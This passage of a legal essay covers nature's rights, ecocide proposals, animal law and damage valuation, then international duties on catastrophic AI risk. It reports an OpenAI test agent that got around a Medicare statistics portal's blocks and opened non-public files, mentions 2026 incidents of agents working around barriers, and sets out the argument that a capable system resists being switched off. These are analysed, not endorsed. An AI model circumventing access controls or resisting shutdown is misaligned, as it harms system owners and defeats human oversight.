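Suppose the altered influenza virus escaped but hardly infected people, and killed seals and seabirds instead. A natural virus did something similar in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu killed about 17,000 elephant seal pups on Argentina's Valdés Peninsula, almost all those born there that season, but infected very few people anywhere. Even if the laboratory's virus wiped out hundreds of species, this would not be a global catastrophe by Rhodes and Kemp's standard unless it also threatened to kill a tenth of humanity.

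How the law should treat nature depends on why the law protects it. People who want to save a forest may value it because it is useful, since it supplies timber, stores carbon or gives hikers pleasure. They may think that the forest, or the animals in it, would matter even if no human ever benefited. Or they may want the forest to have legal rights, which a guardian could enforce in court.

A person can hold any of these views without the others. A law against cruelty can treat a dog's suffering as bad in itself without giving the dog any rights. Companies have rights, although few people think a company matters apart from the people it affects. A parliament could likewise give a river rights simply because that was a convenient way to keep the water clean for towns downstream.

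### Laws written for people

The earliest wildlife treaties regulated how people used animals. In *Governing Prometheans in the Anthropocene*, Kotzé (2022) cites as examples a 1900 convention on African wildlife and a 1911 convention on fur seals, which he says a few powerful states made for their common benefit. In the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, governments wrote that "of all things in the world, people are the most precious", and Principle 1 of the Rio Declaration of 1992 places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

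Kotzé argues that this outlook helped cause the ecological crisis because it treats everything except people as a resource. He admits, however, that there is little empirical evidence directly linking states' reliance on sustainable development to ecological decline. The 1911 fur seal treaty is also evidence against his argument. It banned hunting the seals at sea to save the fur trade, and the herds recovered over the following decades. Self-interest can protect an animal well when people want more of it, though it does little for species that nobody wants.

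A focus on people can also widen the law. Druzin and colleagues trace the precautionary principle to human-centred origins, and on that basis extend it from environmental damage to threats against humanity itself. If governments protect the air and the sea for people's sake, it would be odd to ignore a more direct threat to those people. This is a reasonable argument about the principle's purpose, but it does not help the seals, because a principle meant to protect humanity does not apply to a disaster that does not threaten people.

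### Texts that go further

Several international texts protect nature without mentioning any benefit to people, but the boldest wording tends to be in the parts that bind nobody.

| Text | What it protects apart from human use | Does it bind states? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additional Protocol I on armed conflict (1977), Article 35(3) | The natural environment in wartime | Yes, its parties |
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Every form of life, "regardless of its worth to man" | No. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 111 votes to 1, with the United States against |
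| Antarctic environmental protocol (1991), Article 3 | The "intrinsic value of Antarctica" | Yes, its parties |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992), preamble | The "intrinsic value of biological diversity" | The treaty does, but the preamble creates no duties |
| High Seas Treaty (2023), preamble | The "inherent value of biodiversity" | The treaty does, but the preamble creates no duties |
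| Inter-American Court's climate opinion (2025) | Nature as a holder of rights | No, though courts in the region give such opinions weight |

Judges can use a preamble to interpret the articles that follow it. In the biodiversity convention, most of those articles are as loosely worded as the one on modified organisms, and one confirms each state's right to exploit its own resources. The Antarctic protocol is stronger because it refers to intrinsic value in an operative article. Members must treat that value as a fundamental consideration when planning any activity in Antarctica, and another article bans mining. States could accept these rules fairly easily because Antarctica has no permanent population and nobody was mining there.

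The wartime rule matters most for catastrophic risk. Article 35(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids methods of warfare that are likely to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment", whether or not people suffer. (Article 55 repeats the ban but ties it to the health or survival of the population.) The damage must meet all three conditions, and the negotiators generally understood "long-term" to mean decades. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and lawyers still doubt that the damage lasted long enough to qualify.

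A nuclear winter would probably meet the test, but the rule does not bind the United States, and Britain and France hold that it does not cover nuclear weapons. In its 1996 opinion on those weapons, the ICJ called the environmental provisions powerful constraints on the states that had accepted them, which implied that they did not bind other states.

### Rights for rivers and forests

In 2008 Ecuador became the first country to put nature's rights in its constitution. Article 71 gives nature the right to have its existence "fully respected" and its vital cycles maintained and regenerated (Opinio Juris, 2025). In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court used these provisions to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and Colombia's Supreme Court recognised the Colombian Amazon as a holder of rights in 2018. Recognition does not guarantee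 protection. The Colombian judges ordered the government to help create a pact to protect the forest, but the pact still does not exist, according to Rosas Linhard's *In Landmark Opinion, Inter-American Court of Human Rights Recognizes Rights of Nature*.

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction about 20 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean accept, for an advisory opinion on climate change. In the opinion, published on 3 July 2025, the judges voted four to three to treat nature and its components as subjects of rights, which no international court had done before. They added that states must protect, restore and regenerate ecosystems. Celorio (2025), in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*, expects people to remember this part of the opinion best.

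The court had already said in 2017 that the human right to a healthy environment protects forests, rivers and seas "as legal interests in themselves", even without evidence of a risk to people. The European Court of Human Rights has taken a much narrower view. In *Kyrtatos v Greece* (2003), a mother and son complained that building work was destroying a swamp near their property on the island of Tinos. The judges found that harm to the swamp's birds did not interfere with the applicants' private or family life.

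Verfassungsblog's *The Bloom of Nature's Rights* (2025) presents the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) as the start of an ecocentric paradigm, which puts ecosystems rather than people at the centre. The judges' reasons were more mixed. As the opinion summarises them, nature's rights would secure resources for present and future generations, keep the planet habitable and support human rights. Somebody who cared only about people could accept nearly all of these reasons. The court's 2017 opinion was clearer about nature's intrinsic value, although it did not give nature rights.

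The 2025 opinion also does not explain how anyone could enforce these rights before the court. The American Convention on Human Rights defines a person as a human being, and in 2016 the court had said that organisations could not hold rights under the convention, except for Indigenous and tribal communities and trade unions. The court's president dissented from the new finding. In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López* (Hernandez López, 2025), she argued that states had agreed to protect human beings, so extending the convention to rivers and mountains would need an amendment or a new treaty. She also thought such a change unnecessary, because the right to a healthy environment already protects nature regardless of its usefulness.

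*Nature as a Rights-Holder?* (Moreira Mendonça and Martin, 2026) suggests, as a temporary solution, that people harmed by the same damage could bring the case, and the court could then order measures to restore the ecosystem. This could work for a polluted river with a village beside it, but not for the seals, since a disaster that harmed only animals would leave no human victims who could sue.

Another finding in the opinion matters more for catastrophic risk. The majority said that causing massive and irreversible environmental damage violates a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. This finding also passed by four votes to three, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law. None of the International Law Commission's eight examples of peremptory norms covers the environment. If the court is right, international law already contains something close to a ban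 on causing an ecological catastrophe.

The majority reasoned that no human right can have any effect on an uninhabitable planet, so the law must protect the conditions that make life possible. This is a good reason for states to accept such a norm, but the court deduced the norm largely from general principles instead of showing that states had accepted it. Three weeks later, the ICJ announced no such norm in its climate opinion. The ban also concerns damage to the environment, so it might not cover a virus that killed people but harmed nothing else.

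### Making ecocide a crime

On 9 September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide to the crimes that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try, which are now genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A policy brief from TOAEP, an academic publisher, notes that international criminal justice has given the environment little attention so far. One existing war crime covers environmental damage, but only if the damage is widespread, long-term and severe, and clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

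The best-known definition of ecocide comes from an expert panel that the campaign group Stop Ecocide set up. It covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows of "a substantial likelihood" that the acts will cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. The crime would apply in peacetime, and prosecutors would not need to show that any person suffered, or even that the damage happened.

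Human interests still count in this definition. The panel defined "wanton" as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A lawful dam that destroyed a habitat would therefore not be ecocide if it benefited people enough. Like McKinnon's postericide, ecocide would be hard to apply to unlikely disasters, since a 1-in-a-million chance of wiping out the world's seals is not a substantial likelihood.

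Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* reported on 20 November 2026 that the amendment to recognize ecocide was still pending. In The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, Jojo Mehta of Stop Ecocide International says that the initiative has moved "at rocket speed", given that few people had heard of ecocide some years ago. But two thirds of the ICC's members (84 of the current 125) would have to approve the amendment, and states would then have to ratify it.

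Governments are also unlikely to add a fifth crime to the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction soon, because they are struggling to keep the court working. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court. According to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), some member states have responded by proposing to exempt heads of state or limit the court's power over citizens of non-member states. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* adds that seven countries announced their withdrawal within a year.

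Governments have been more willing to act against smugglers. Members of the UN convention on organised crime voted 83 to 12, with 27 abstentions, to negotiate a protocol on wildlife trafficking, illegal mining and the illegal waste trade (Mail & Guardian, *UN backs negotiations on global protocol to tackle environmental crime*, 2026). The drafters are to finish by 2028 if possible. The protocol would help police forces cooperate, but it would not cover activities that their home state had licensed, such as the influenza experiment. A few countries have gone further on their own. Belgium added ecocide to its penal code in 2024, though only for matters under the federal government's control, such as the North Sea and nuclear waste.

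### Whales, seals and farm animals

Protecting nature can conflict with protecting individual animals. The biodiversity convention commits its members to controlling or eradicating alien species that threaten ecosystems, which often means killing healthy rats, goats or stoats. Whether people support this may depend on whether they put more value on the ecosystem or on each animal's life. International law mostly gives priority to the ecosystem. Treaties limit trade in endangered species and protect some habitats, but no worldwide treaty covers the welfare of animals in general. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and almost none of them belong to a species that conservation treaties protect.

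The ICJ's best-known case about animals was *Whaling in the Antarctic*, in which Australia sued Japan. The 1946 whaling convention allows governments to permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan had used this exception to keep hunting in the Antarctic despite a ban on commercial whaling. In March 2014 the Court decided by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's permits did not qualify. It accepted that research may involve killing whales, but asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales. It had also hardly examined whether it could kill fewer.

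The ruling saved whales, but the judges did not consider the whales' interests. They said that governments disagreed about whaling policy and that settling the matter was not the Court's role. The convention describes whale stocks as "great natural resources" and aims at the orderly development of the whaling industry. Japan started a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015, then left the convention in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

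In the same year as the whaling judgment, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a European Union ban on seal products, which Canada and Norway had challenged. The EU argued that its citizens found the way hunters killed seals morally unacceptable, and the Appellate Body agreed that a government may restrict trade to protect public morals of this kind. The ban failed only because its exceptions treated some sellers unfairly, and the EU then rewrote them. Trade law therefore allows a government to act against cruelty abroad, but the legal justification is the public's moral beliefs rather than the animals' welfare.

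The legal scholar Anne Peters wants a "global animal law" that would give animals rights of their own. As De Vido explains the argument, an animal protected only by a welfare standard can lose that protection whenever people want something else. A right would create a presumption against violating the animal's basic interests and prevent people from routinely sacrificing them for trivial reasons. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, since a welfare standard for cages assumes that animals will be caged. But states that will not agree on drought plans or virus samples are very unlikely to accept a treaty that could end most livestock farming.

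### The price of six hectares

Courts sometimes have to put a monetary value on damage to nature. The ICJ did this for the first time in February 2018, in a case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland, removing almost 300 trees and clearing 6.19 hectares of vegetation. The Court had already ruled that the land belonged to Costa Rica, so it only had to decide the amount of compensation.

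| Environmental damage | Costa Rica claimed | The Court awarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost or impaired goods and services | $2,823,111.74 | $120,000.00 |
| Restoration | $57,634.08 | $2,708.39 |
| Total | $2,880,745.82 | $122,708.39 |

Costa Rica's experts claimed compensation for six of the services the wetland provided, including timber, clean air, protection from natural hazards and a habitat for wildlife. They took most of the prices from studies of other places and assumed the site would need 50 years to recover. Nicaragua proposed paying what it would cost to protect a similar area until the wetland recovered. Costa Rica paid landowners $309 per hectare a year for such work, or about $1,900 a year for 6.19 hectares. Over 20 to 30 years, with later payments discounted, the total came to between $27,000 and $35,000.

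The judges adopted neither method and instead made what they called an overall assessment of the wetland. They found proof of damage to four of the six services. Nicaragua had also corrected Costa Rica's calculation and reached $84,296. The Court thought this figure needed adjusting and awarded $120,000, but did not show how it reached that sum. It awarded almost twice as much, $236,032.16, for Costa Rica's expenses, such as satellite images and a dyke to close one of the channels.

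The judgment established that a state can claim compensation for damage to the environment itself, even if nobody was using the land. This is an advance on the Trail smelter case, where the tribunal awarded money only for damage that farmers and landowners had suffered. But the Court measured the damage through lost goods and services, so any value the wetland had in itself counted only if it could also be priced as a good or service.

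The method doesn't work for a catastrophe. The award for goods and services was about $19,400 per hectare. At that rate, the Amazon rainforest's roughly 550 million hectares would be worth about $10.7 trillion, or around a tenth of annual world output. But pricing six hectares this way assumes that the rest of the forest is still there to shelter the birds and restore the soil, so the same rate can't be used to value the last six hectares or the whole forest.

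### Which disaster is worse?

Chytrid fungus, which the amphibian trade spread around the world, has caused a disaster that mostly spared humans. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species over half a century, including 90 that they presumed extinct. Very few people noticed, although the loss may also have harmed human health. In 2022 Michael Springborn and colleagues linked the disappearance of frogs from parts of Costa Rica and Panama to a rise in malaria there, probably because fewer animals were eating mosquitoes.

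Definitions of catastrophe differ in how they treat a disaster like this. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Druzin and colleagues call a good working definition, covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Such life could include another intelligent species or intelligent machines as well as humans. The loss of frogs, however, counts only if it affects the future of intelligent life. The table shows how different standards apply to some invented disasters.

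| Disaster | Does it kill 10% of humanity? | Is it existential in Bostrom's sense? | Is it a catastrophe for other life? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A virus kills a billion people and spares other species | Yes | Only if civilisation never recovers its potential | No |
| A fungus wipes out most amphibians and reptiles, and few people die | No | No | Yes |
| Humanity dies out, and another intelligent species later flourishes | Yes | Perhaps not | Depends on the cause |
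| A nuclear winter kills most people and many species | Yes | If the loss is permanent | Yes |

Deciding that the fungus is a catastrophe does not show how much a government should spend to prevent it. Suppose that a government can afford only one of two safeguards. One removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 1 million people. The other removes a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster that would wipe out 500 species:

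- Expected human deaths prevented: 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000
- Expected extinctions prevented: 1/100 × 500 = 5

The safeguard for species is the better choice only if preventing one extinction is worth more than saving 200 people. No treaty or judgment contains a rule for weighing extinctions against human deaths, and people who agree that species matter in themselves could still disagree enormously about how to compare them. Someone who thinks human life always comes first would choose the other safeguard even if it prevented only one death.

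Many legal duties do not require governments to weigh human lives against those of other species. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention define harm to include harm to the environment, as well as to people and property. A government whose laboratory might start a disastrous outbreak among another country's wildlife would therefore have to assess the danger and take precautions. The biodiversity convention also fits such an outbreak better than it fits a human pandemic, because its duty to control modified organisms mainly concerns harm to other species. The International Health Regulations, by contrast, would do little until the virus threatened human health. Governments do have to rank human and nonhuman interests, however, when money runs short or when protecting nature would harm people.

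### An ecocentric law and its difficulties

De Vido would apply ecocentrism to all of international law, not just environmental treaties. She uses "environment" to mean people, other living beings and natural objects together, with people as part of the whole rather than its masters. She draws on ecofeminism, which connects the exploitation of nature with the oppression of women and other groups, and argues that international law reflects both.

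In global health, De Vido would recognise the right of every human, non-human being and ecosystem to be part of a healthy environment. Companies and individuals would share responsibility for preventing pandemics, including by addressing causes such as wildlife markets and habitat destruction. When the UN Security Council authorised the use of force, it would have to require respect for the environment. De Vido would also rewrite the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which described the environment as the living space of human beings, so that judges considered how these weapons affect the rights of all species and ecosystems. She finds an early example of her approach in Colombia, where a tribunal set up under the peace agreement recognised two Indigenous territories as victims of the civil war.

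De Vido's proposals on pandemics are the most useful for catastrophic risk, but a government could adopt most of them purely for people's sake. The WHO Pandemic Agreement already contains an article on "One Health", the idea that the health of people, animals and ecosystems is connected. De Vido quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who thought the interests of people and the environment would often align closely enough that nobody would need to choose between them. An ecocentric law would make the most difference where those interests conflict, which is also where governments have the strongest reasons to reject it.

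De Vido accepts that states may resist, and suggests interpreting existing rules ecocentrically as well as writing new ones. The Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion shows that interpretation can achieve something. But if judges find duties in a treaty that its members never expected, governments can ignore the ruling or leave the treaty, as Japan left the whaling convention after a much more cautious judgment.

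Nature also needs human representatives. Patricia Pérez Goldberg, another of the Inter-American judges who dissented in 2025, warned that without clear criteria for choosing them, people could use nature's rights to pursue their own agendas. Existing law offers partial solutions. Children and companies already have others act for them, and the Whanganui River has two official guardians, one nominated by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. This works because the tribes have a long relationship with the river. Choosing a guardian for the seals of the Southern Ocean would be harder, and two honest guardians might disagree about whether to approve a wind farm that would reduce emissions but kill birds.

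The lack of a rule for conflicts with human rights is a more serious weakness. The Inter-American Court affirmed a human right to development and said judges should interpret the principles favouring people and those favouring nature in harmony, but gave little guidance for cases where harmony is impossible. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and scientists are developing gene drives that could drastically reduce the mosquitoes that carry it, or perhaps eliminate some species. If those mosquitoes had a right to exist, their guardian could ask a court to stop the release of the gene drives. De Vido says ecocentrism lets humanity defend itself against lethal viruses, so she would presumably allow a defence against malaria too, but she offers no test for how far such a defence may go.

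Peters's distinction between basic and trivial interests could form part of a test. Judges could compare how serious each interest is and ask whether a less destructive measure would be enough, much as they already do when human rights conflict. A government could then release the gene drive if many people were still dying despite bed nets, drugs and vaccines, but a company could not wipe out a species to make a product slightly cheaper. Judges would still have to choose when both interests were basic, for example if a poor country needed to grow food on the last land where several species survive.

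## What does international law now require of states about catastrophic AI risk?

At least three treaties apply to the influenza laboratory, though poorly. No treaty in force was written for companies that train advanced AI systems, so anyone who argues that states must already control the danger has to rely on general rules of international law.

The danger is that people could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Druzin and colleagues divide it into the control problem (whether people could stop or correct a system) and the alignment problem (whether it would do what people meant). People could repair the damage from a misbehaving system if they could still switch it off, and they could probably live with a system they couldn't switch off if it behaved well. Solving neither problem would be disastrous, and Druzin and colleagues think humanity may get only one chance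 to avoid that.

### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues say yes. Their argument has four premises:

- Precaution is a general principle of international law.
- The principle applies outside environmental law, including to dangerous technology.
- The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including threats that private companies create.
- Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but enough of them are alarmed to trigger the duty.

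Most of the support for calling precaution a general principle comes from environmental treaties and legal textbooks. Several of the scholars cited for this view instead claim that precaution is customary law, and the judges who have considered the question have mostly avoided answering it. The bigger problem is what precaution requires. One of the cited textbooks says that states have no uniform understanding of what it means. Another, by the late ICJ judge James Crawford, describes it as something that can justify regulation, which is much weaker than a duty to restrict AI.

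Their best reply is that courts have already built precaution into undisputed duties. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal made precaution part of due diligence. In 2001, in a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the tribunal had said that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the plant's risks. This reply is persuasive, but it changes the conclusion, because it supports a duty to take care, which varies with the circumstances, rather than a separate duty to prevent extinction.

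The claim that precaution applies beyond the environment is weaker. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that it does not do so in general international law, and the WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the principle still lacked "authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety in support of the claim. But governments deliberately wrote precaution into those treaties, which could equally suggest that it does not apply where they left it out.

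A European Union case about slimming drugs, *Artegodan*, offers stronger support for a broad precautionary principle. The EU's founding treaty mentioned precaution only in connection with the environment, but in 2002 the judges held that the principle also covered public health and consumer safety. The drug companies still won, partly because regulators had no new scientific evidence against their products. And EU members share a legislature and a court, so a principle that binds them does not necessarily bind the United States or China.

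The right to life is the strongest part of the argument that states already have duties about catastrophic AI risk. Companies have no direct duties under human rights treaties, but states must supervise them. The duty to protect life also covers natural hazards, since the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in 2008 for failing to protect a town from mudslides. For AI, the kind of rules the Court required after the Istanbul methane explosion could mean licences for training the largest systems, protection against theft, and inspectors who understand the work.

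However, those cases involved mud, methane and reservoirs near particular towns, and nobody doubted that such things can kill. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat that low-lying islands would face in 10 to 15 years. But the Committee rejected the islanders' claim under the right to life, and found instead that Australia had violated their rights to family life and to their culture. General Comment 36 does endorse precaution, but only in a passage about the environment.

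Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of that comment, gave the best answer to this objection. He said a state cannot protect life effectively if it steps in only at the last minute, so it has to deal with causes. That is a good reason to extend the duty to AI, although no court has done so. A claimant would have trouble using the duty against the two leading AI states, since the United States does not accept that it covers threats from private actors and China has not ratified the covenant.

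For expert opinion, the article relies partly on a 2022 survey in which over a third of language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Researchers can agree that this is plausible without thinking it likely. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published a larger survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities. The median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

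Opponents of regulation say this is not evidence. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is not, so governments should wait until they know more. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said a proposed California law would require developers to write "speculative fiction". A survey of worried people also does not give the coherent account of a possible disaster that the German judges required in the collider case.

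AI researchers do have such an account. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve that goal, and a capable enough system might succeed in avoiding it. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents worked around barriers meant to stop them, are evidence for one step in this account, but not that any system could kill everyone. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador at the climate talks of 1991, who said of waiting for conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This is a fair point about delay, but it does not settle how much a government should spend or what it should forbid, particularly if the government believes that a less careful rival would take the lead.

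The argument gives reasonable support to a modest duty for states with frontier AI companies to investigate the danger, supervise the companies, respond to credible warnings and share what they learn with other states. It doesn't support the article's boldest suggestion, that no AI product should go on sale until people fully understand its possible effects, including existential ones. The article concedes that this shift in the burden of proof lacks enough international support. The rule would also ban nearly all present systems, because developers cannot fully explain how those systems work. The article leaves the form of regulation to other researchers.

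### What governments and companies have agreed to

| Instrument | Who has accepted it | What it obliges anyone to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Very little until it enters into force |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law throughout the EU | Developers that offer the most capable models there must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents |
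| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Created by the General Assembly | The panel reports every year; states have no duty to act on its reports |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | The two governments | To talk and to set up the channel, with no published details |
| White House accord (2026) | President Trump and six technology companies | Nothing that a court could enforce |

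The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. According to Eunews, the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed only one ratification, from the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. The United States and Britain have signed the treaty, but China and Australia have not.

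Until a signatory ratifies a treaty or makes clear that it will not, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government that has signed the convention could hardly breach that duty by regulating AI too little, because the convention is loosely worded. It requires members to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but they do not have to impose one.

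The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for catastrophic risk. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each member chooses between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the rules, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU says it will use its AI Act.

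The EU AI Act is the law of one regional bloc, but it probably contains the most demanding binding rule on catastrophic AI risk anywhere. Its chapter on general-purpose models requires their developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Act's preamble includes problems of controlling a model among them. The duty applies to American companies that offer such models in Europe. Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act does not directly confront extinction. That is true of its main rules, which classify uses of AI by risk, but the chapter on general-purpose models comes closer.

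The UN mainly contributes information. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write a yearly report that cannot prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss AI. Both cover only non-military uses of AI. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, although the United States objected. A good report could still have legal effects, because a government would find it harder to claim that a danger was unforeseeable after the panel had described it.

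The United States and China announced the most politically important arrangement. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, they added a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so the American wording does not mean the talks cover only systems cleverer than people. The two governments planned the next exchange for November.

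InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel for AI incidents and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The convention that followed Chernobyl settled all of these questions for nuclear accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, China specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Without those steps, the US government might have nothing to pass on, because a company could know about an incident for weeks before any official did.

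Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and it is not a treaty because no other state is involved. Another government could still cite it as evidence of what a careful AI company does, much as a judge might use a non-binding laboratory guideline.

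### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test was looking for information about public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and opened files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that these files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

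OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion happened, it told the Australian government by emailing a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company said it had been checking the facts before giving notice. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

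No court has ruled on the case, so what follows is only an analysis of how the existing rules would probably apply.

The agent's break-in was almost certainly not the United States' own conduct. International law has no separate category for acts of software, so the agent's conduct would count as OpenAI's. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that American officials ordered or controlled the test, or later adopted the agent's conduct as their own. If a company had run such a test on a government's instructions, the conduct might count as the state's, even if nobody had told the agent to break in.

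**Did the United States owe Australia any care?** Under the Corfu Channel principle, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. This might cover a computer intrusion launched from American soil, but governments disagree about whether the principle is binding online. Germany and the Netherlands have said it is, while Britain and Israel have expressed doubts. In 2015 a group of UN experts included a similar rule in a list of voluntary norms, which suggests that states were not ready to accept it as law.

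Australia would also have to name the right that the intrusion violated. France has said that a foreign government may breach French sovereignty by entering French computer systems without permission, but Britain denies that international law contains such a rule. Governments routinely spy on one another's computers, and few lawyers think that reading files is unlawful in itself. If the American government could have opened these files without breaking international law, it can hardly be at fault for failing to stop a company from doing so.

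**Was there a breach?** If the duty did apply, the United States could plausibly have said in June that it had little warning, because OpenAI's agents did not attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, until July. It could also have pointed out that federal law already makes hacking a crime. Ignorance would be a much weaker defence today. If another company's agents broke into a foreign hospital next year, and the United States still had no system for supervising such tests or learning about accidents, the hospital's government would have a fairly good argument that the United States had not taken due care.

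The harm was probably not significant. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The International Law Commission's 2001 articles require physical consequences and a real detrimental effect on something like health, property or the environment. Copying some statistics would not qualify. The incident is worrying because it suggests what more capable agents could do on more important systems, but a claim for past damage has to be based on the damage that occurred.

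Australia can protest to the United States, ask for information and seek assurances that it will supervise such tests. It cannot take the United States to the International Court of Justice without its consent, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986. Even if Australia won, it would probably get an apology rather than money. It would also have to explain why its own systems missed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays in Canberra as well.

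Australia's most useful legal tool is probably the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, completed in 2001, long before such agents existed. Australia and the United States are both members, and the convention requires them to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computers and to help each other investigate. Australia has set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone broke Australian law. If the police opened a case, they could ask their American counterparts to obtain OpenAI's records.

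A conviction would be harder, because the convention covers intentional access and OpenAI says its models took actions that it "did not intend". The convention also makes companies liable when poor supervision allows a crime, but only if a human acting under the company's authority commits it. If nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to break in, this rule may not apply, however poor the supervision was. Governments could close that gap with an amendment of a few lines, which would be easier to negotiate than a new treaty.

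| | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Invented case: an agent shuts down a foreign hospital in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it the home state's own conduct? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not, if a private company ran the agent |
| Did the home state owe a duty of care? | Doubtful | Probably, since patients could die |
| Did it breach the duty? | Hard to show | Much easier to show after the incidents of 2026 |
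| Was the harm significant? | Probably not | Yes |
| What could the victim state claim? | Information, assurances and help with a criminal investigation | Compensation too, if the home state accepts a court or agrees to pay |

### A treaty that would stop the largest training runs

The most detailed proposal for a binding treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more capable general AI but let people keep using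 safe existing systems.

The draft would ban training an AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Anyone who wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to declare the work and accept monitoring. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 20 times the proposed limit.

Checking would start with the chips. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. Sixteen of them would therefore manage about 6.4 × 10^15 a second:

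- Time to reach 10^22 operations: about 18 days
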